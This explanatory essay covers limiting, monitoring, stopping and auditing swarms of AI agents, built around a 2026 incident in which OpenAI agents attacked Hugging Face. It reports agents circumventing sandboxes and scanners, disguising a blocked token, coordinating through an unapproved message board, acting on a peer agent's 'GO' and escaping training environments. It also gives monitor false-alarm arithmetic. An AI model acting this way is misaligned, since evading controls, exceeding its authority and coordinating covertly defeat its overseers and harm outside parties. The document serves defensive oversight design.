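The attack is mainly evidence about learned cooperation, because no central agent started the others or controlled their work. It is also somewhat relevant to orchestrators, because OpenAI's official tool lets a model launch a small number of sub-agents and delegate tasks to them. If OpenAI's explanation is right, training a model to work in such a team can also make it more likely to cooperate with agents outside the team, through channels nobody approved.

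That may not apply to every kind of orchestrator. PARL trains the orchestrator to delegate but not to exchange messages with peers. Nobody has reported testing whether a model trained this way would use an improvised message board.

PHASEONE[big] and JAN183411 also show that agents can take on an orchestrator's work without anyone giving them the role. A limit on how many sub-agents an orchestrator may start would not have restrained either agent, because OpenAI had started the agents they directed, in separate runs.

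## Limiting and supervising many agents

The person or company running a swarm can set limits before a run, supervise the agents while they work, and keep records to review afterwards. OpenAI had all three kinds of protection when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents got around the limits and nobody stopped them in time.

### Limits for the whole team

If an operator lets each of 100 agents spend $50, the team can spend $5,000 without any agent breaking its limit. An operator who wants to spend at most $50 therefore has to set that limit for the team as a whole. The same applies to other limits:

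| Team-wide limit on | Failure it addresses | What it costs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once, and agents started in total | Runaway spawning | Very broad tasks take longer or stay incomplete | One agent deleting the wrong folder |
| Levels of delegation | Sub-agents starting their own sub-agents | A sub-agent has to hand back a job that turns out to be too big | An orchestrator launching group after group |
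| Spending | Large bills and endless retries | Work may stop just short of an answer | Harmful acts that cost almost nothing |
| Requests to each outside site | Overloading the site | Sub-agents wait their turn | The content of the requests |

Both limits in the first row are necessary. An orchestrator that can run only 100 sub-agents at once could still start another 100 each time a group finishes, reaching 1,000 after ten groups. With only one level of delegation, the swarm in the earlier example of runaway spawning would have had ten sub-agents instead of 1,110.

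A shared budget also has to work when many agents check it at the same moment. In the earlier example, 100 agents each saw that $50 remained, and each made a $10 call. Reservations prevent this. Before making a call, an agent asks a central ledger to set aside the most the call could cost, and the ledger handles these requests one at a time. With $50 left, the first five agents get $10 each and the other 95 are refused. But reservations can hold up useful work. If a call that might cost $10 usually costs $2, five agents reserve the whole $50 but usually spend only $10 of it.

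The operator can limit outside requests by sending all the team's traffic through one gateway, a server that counts the requests to each site. If the gateway allows 60 requests a minute to each site, 100 sub-agents that each need 15 pages from the same site take 25 minutes to get them. A second team with its own gateway would double the load on the site, so the limit should cover everything the operator runs.

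Software outside the model has to enforce all these limits, because an instruction in a prompt only makes an act less likely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case with a single agent. OpenAI had told an internal model to post a result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. When its sandbox blocked this, the model spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted the result, whereas earlier models had given up.

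A persistent model may therefore keep looking for a way round a limit, especially if stopping earns it no reward. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Permissions for each subtask

A sub-agent should get only the access its subtask requires, and should lose that access when the subtask ends. This limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or reads a misleading page. However, someone has to work out what each subtask needs, and a sub-agent with too little access has to stop and ask for more. The orchestrator shouldn't have the final say on access, because rewarding it for finished subtasks can lead it to grant too much.

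*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for limiting and supervising agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and make its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. If another agent persuades a sub-agent to delete a folder it has no permission to delete, the file system will block the deletion.

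Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for the company's package store. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw that turned this ordinary login into administrator access. Separate logins would have made it easier to see which agent had used the flaw and to shut out that agent alone, though they would not have removed the flaw itself.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July. On 8 July, an agent found that it could leave messages in the rebuilt store without logging in. Permissions therefore have to cover every service the agents can reach, including those nobody thinks of as a way to communicate.

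Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one sub-agent can read customer records but can't go online, and another can go online but can't read the records. If the first includes customer details in its report and the orchestrator passes the report to the second, the details can end up on a public website. To prevent this, the operator has to control where information goes after an agent reads it, which is harder than controlling which agents can read it.

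### Reviewing 4,000 steps

Moonshot AI said a Kimi K2.6 swarm could take up to 4,000 steps. At 15 seconds a step, a person would need almost 17 hours to review them all. The swarm would probably finish much sooner, because up to 300 sub-agents would share the steps. Reviewing a random 5% of the steps would take 50 minutes, but would have a 95% chance of missing a single harmful step.

An automatic monitor can check every step, but it sometimes flags harmless ones. If it flags 0.1% of harmless steps, a harmless run of 4,000 steps produces four false alarms on average. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%, so pausing at every alarm would interrupt nearly every run. To average only one false alarm in ten runs, the monitor could flag just one harmless step in 40,000.

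Real alarms are also easy to overlook among so many false ones. Suppose one run in 100 contains a harmful step, and the monitor catches 90% of such steps. Over 100 runs it raises about 400 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 445 is real.

A slower second check can help. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 20 false alarms remain, and one alarm in 24 is real. But the two checks together now catch only about 86% of harmful steps.

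OpenAI describes a system of this general kind that it uses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies widely. The post doesn't give error rates, so it is unclear how many harmful acts the system misses or how often it interrupts harmless work.

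### Single acts, sequences and combined effects

An operator can save reviewers' time by requiring approval only for irreversible acts, such as deleting records, making a payment or sending an email. If 12 of the 4,000 steps are irreversible, a person can review them all in 24 minutes, at two minutes each. But the work has to wait for each decision, which may take hours at night. Someone must also recognise the irreversible acts in advance, and some look harmless. Reading a private file changes nothing on the disk, but nobody can take the contents back if they reach a public report.

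Another model can do some of this checking. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the auto-review feature sends actions that require extra permission to a second model, which can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company examined from the July attack.

Approving actions one at a time doesn't work well when each step looks harmless but the sequence is dangerous. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its login token, the model disguised the token and continued. OpenAI then paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

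OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which timed out before it could run. If it had run on a machine shared with other agents, it could have destroyed their work too, so the "low severity" rating seems to reflect the outcome of the attempt more than its danger.

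Monitoring each agent's session separately can miss harm that agents cause together, such as overloading a website with requests that are each permitted. The essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that making models well behaved one at a time isn't enough. To assess the team's combined effect, a reviewer looks at what all the agents have done to the same website, person, file or account.

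Checking every combination of agents isn't practical, because 100 sub-agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Checking the places where their work comes together is easier. The gateway can show the total load on each site, a comparison of files can show all the changes to a program, and the final report can show whether separate searches have together revealed too much about a private person.

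Even this can be too much for one model to read, since the 100 sub-agents in the earlier example read 3 million tokens. A monitor that reads summaries instead can miss the same details the orchestrator misses. Some effects also become visible only after the damage has begun.

The operator may also have to monitor activity across runs, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from many separate runs. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or runs a reason to escalate an alert. This would address part of what went wrong on 27 June, when staff noticed the message board but decided not to stop the evaluation.

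Matt Chessen, an expert at the research organisation RAND, says in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* that swarms' capabilities are already ahead of people's ability to monitor and supervise them. The July attack supports this only partly, because OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the evaluations involved. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that effective monitoring was possible. But this is OpenAI's assessment of its own system on a case it had already studied closely, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

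### Stopping the whole team

An orchestrator and its sub-agents usually run as separate programs. If the operator stops the orchestrator, a sub-agent partway through a search can keep running because it already has its instructions, tools and access. It may not detect that the orchestrator has stopped until it tries to return its result. Any agents it has started and any queued jobs can still run too. Stopping only the sub-agents may not work either, because the orchestrator may start replacements when their subtasks fail.

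A safer order is to block new agents first, then withdraw the team's access to outside systems, end every program that belongs to the run, and check that none is left. This requires every agent to have a label identifying its run. A sudden stop can leave work half done, such as a database with only some records updated, so the operator may also need a way to restore the earlier version.

Stopping the agents doesn't remove the access they have created. On 9 July, for example, agents obtained one-year passes to the package store. On 19 July, an agent created an administrator account there at 16:48 UTC. OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, but they didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next day.

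The responders received an alert at 12:03 but did not begin stopping the runs until more than five hours later. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including some for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the pause on 19 July would have come by about 13:03, before the agents reached the secrets.

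A one-hour response would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents made a Hugging Face server reveal its credentials at 04:38 and posted them on the message board 26 minutes later. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if staff don't respond quickly, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. This would be faster, but it would make false alarms more disruptive. With four false alarms per run, almost no run would finish if every alarm ended it.

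### Records that establish responsibility

After an accident, an investigator can use the orchestration trace, the record of who started whom and what followed, to find the decisions that contributed to it. Suppose sub-agent 57 deletes a customer's folder. The user may have asked for this by mistake, the orchestrator may have given a careless instruction, or the sub-agent may have ignored a clear one. To tell these apart, the trace has to answer several questions:

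| Question | What the trace has to record |
|---|---|
| Which agent did it? | An identity for each agent, and the login it used for each action |
| Who told it to? | The user's request, the orchestrator's instructions and the messages the agent read |
| Why was it able to? | Its permissions, who granted them and when they were due to end |
| Did anyone approve it? | What the approver saw, who the approver was and the answer |
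| What produced the decision? | The versions of the model, prompts and software |
| Did anyone try to stop it? | Alarms, stop commands and the time each agent actually stopped |

The record of messages matters because an agent may mistake another agent's message for permission. During the July attack, one agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. An investigator with the messages and approvals, as well as the list of commands, could see why the agent continued and that no person had authorised it.

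The software that runs the tools should write the trace, because an agent's own account may be false. NIST's principles call for a record that agents can't alter and reveals tampering. One way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The operator also has to keep a copy of the latest code out of the agents' reach, or an agent could rewrite the whole record and calculate new codes.

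Zhang has released a standard format for orchestration traces and a program that checks whether a trace fits it. A standard format makes missing information easier to notice, though it can't show whether the recorded information is true.

Detailed traces take up storage and may contain every private document the agents read, so the operator has to protect them too. A trace can show that an agent read "GO" before continuing, but not whether it would have continued anyway. The agent's written reasoning may not settle this either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

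### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each workload before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covers all tool use. The company is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This could prevent a repeat of the "GO" episode, but the conformity experiments suggest that making models more resistant to bad advice can also make them reject good advice.

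The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months, and its headline links the pause to agents probing government websites.

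Training resumed without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from later that month, describes the new offline environments and tests in which teams of agents tried to break out of them. In those tests, agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses.

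According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort. METR and Redwood Research reported the day before that they had found weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

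In August, by contrast, Anthropic argued that its existing safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to pause its most capable models, and cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. A pause prevents new incidents in the paused work, but it also delays research, including some safety research. A pause is therefore more useful if the developer decides in advance what it has to fix before restarting.

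### Rules that cover groups of agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", the US government's official term since September. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when "one or more SI agents" take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This wording covers groups of agents, with or without an orchestrator.

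The definition applies less clearly when one agent instructs another. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. The agent's decision to continue after "GO" was probably uninstructed, because the agent that posted "GO" was neither the operator nor an adversarial source. The case is harder to classify if a malicious web page takes over one sub-agent, which then misleads fifty others. The agencies treat an action caused by text planted on such a page as instructed, but the fifty agents never read the page.

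The practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* include many of the same safeguards as OpenAI's plan, such as minimal access, a monitored gateway and ways to stop agents quickly. They also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting, operators should check that the monitors, records and shutdown mechanisms work. Operators should also define the permitted actions for each agent, but they still have to add limits for the team, as the $5,000 example shows.

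Outside organisations also need to know when agents have harmed them. Beyond any legal duty to report, the practices encourage developers to share information with the government and, where appropriate, the public. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices still leave victims dangerously exposed. OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face nine days before OpenAI told the company they were responsible, which supports this concern.

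Some officials have used existing powers instead. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law. The changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.
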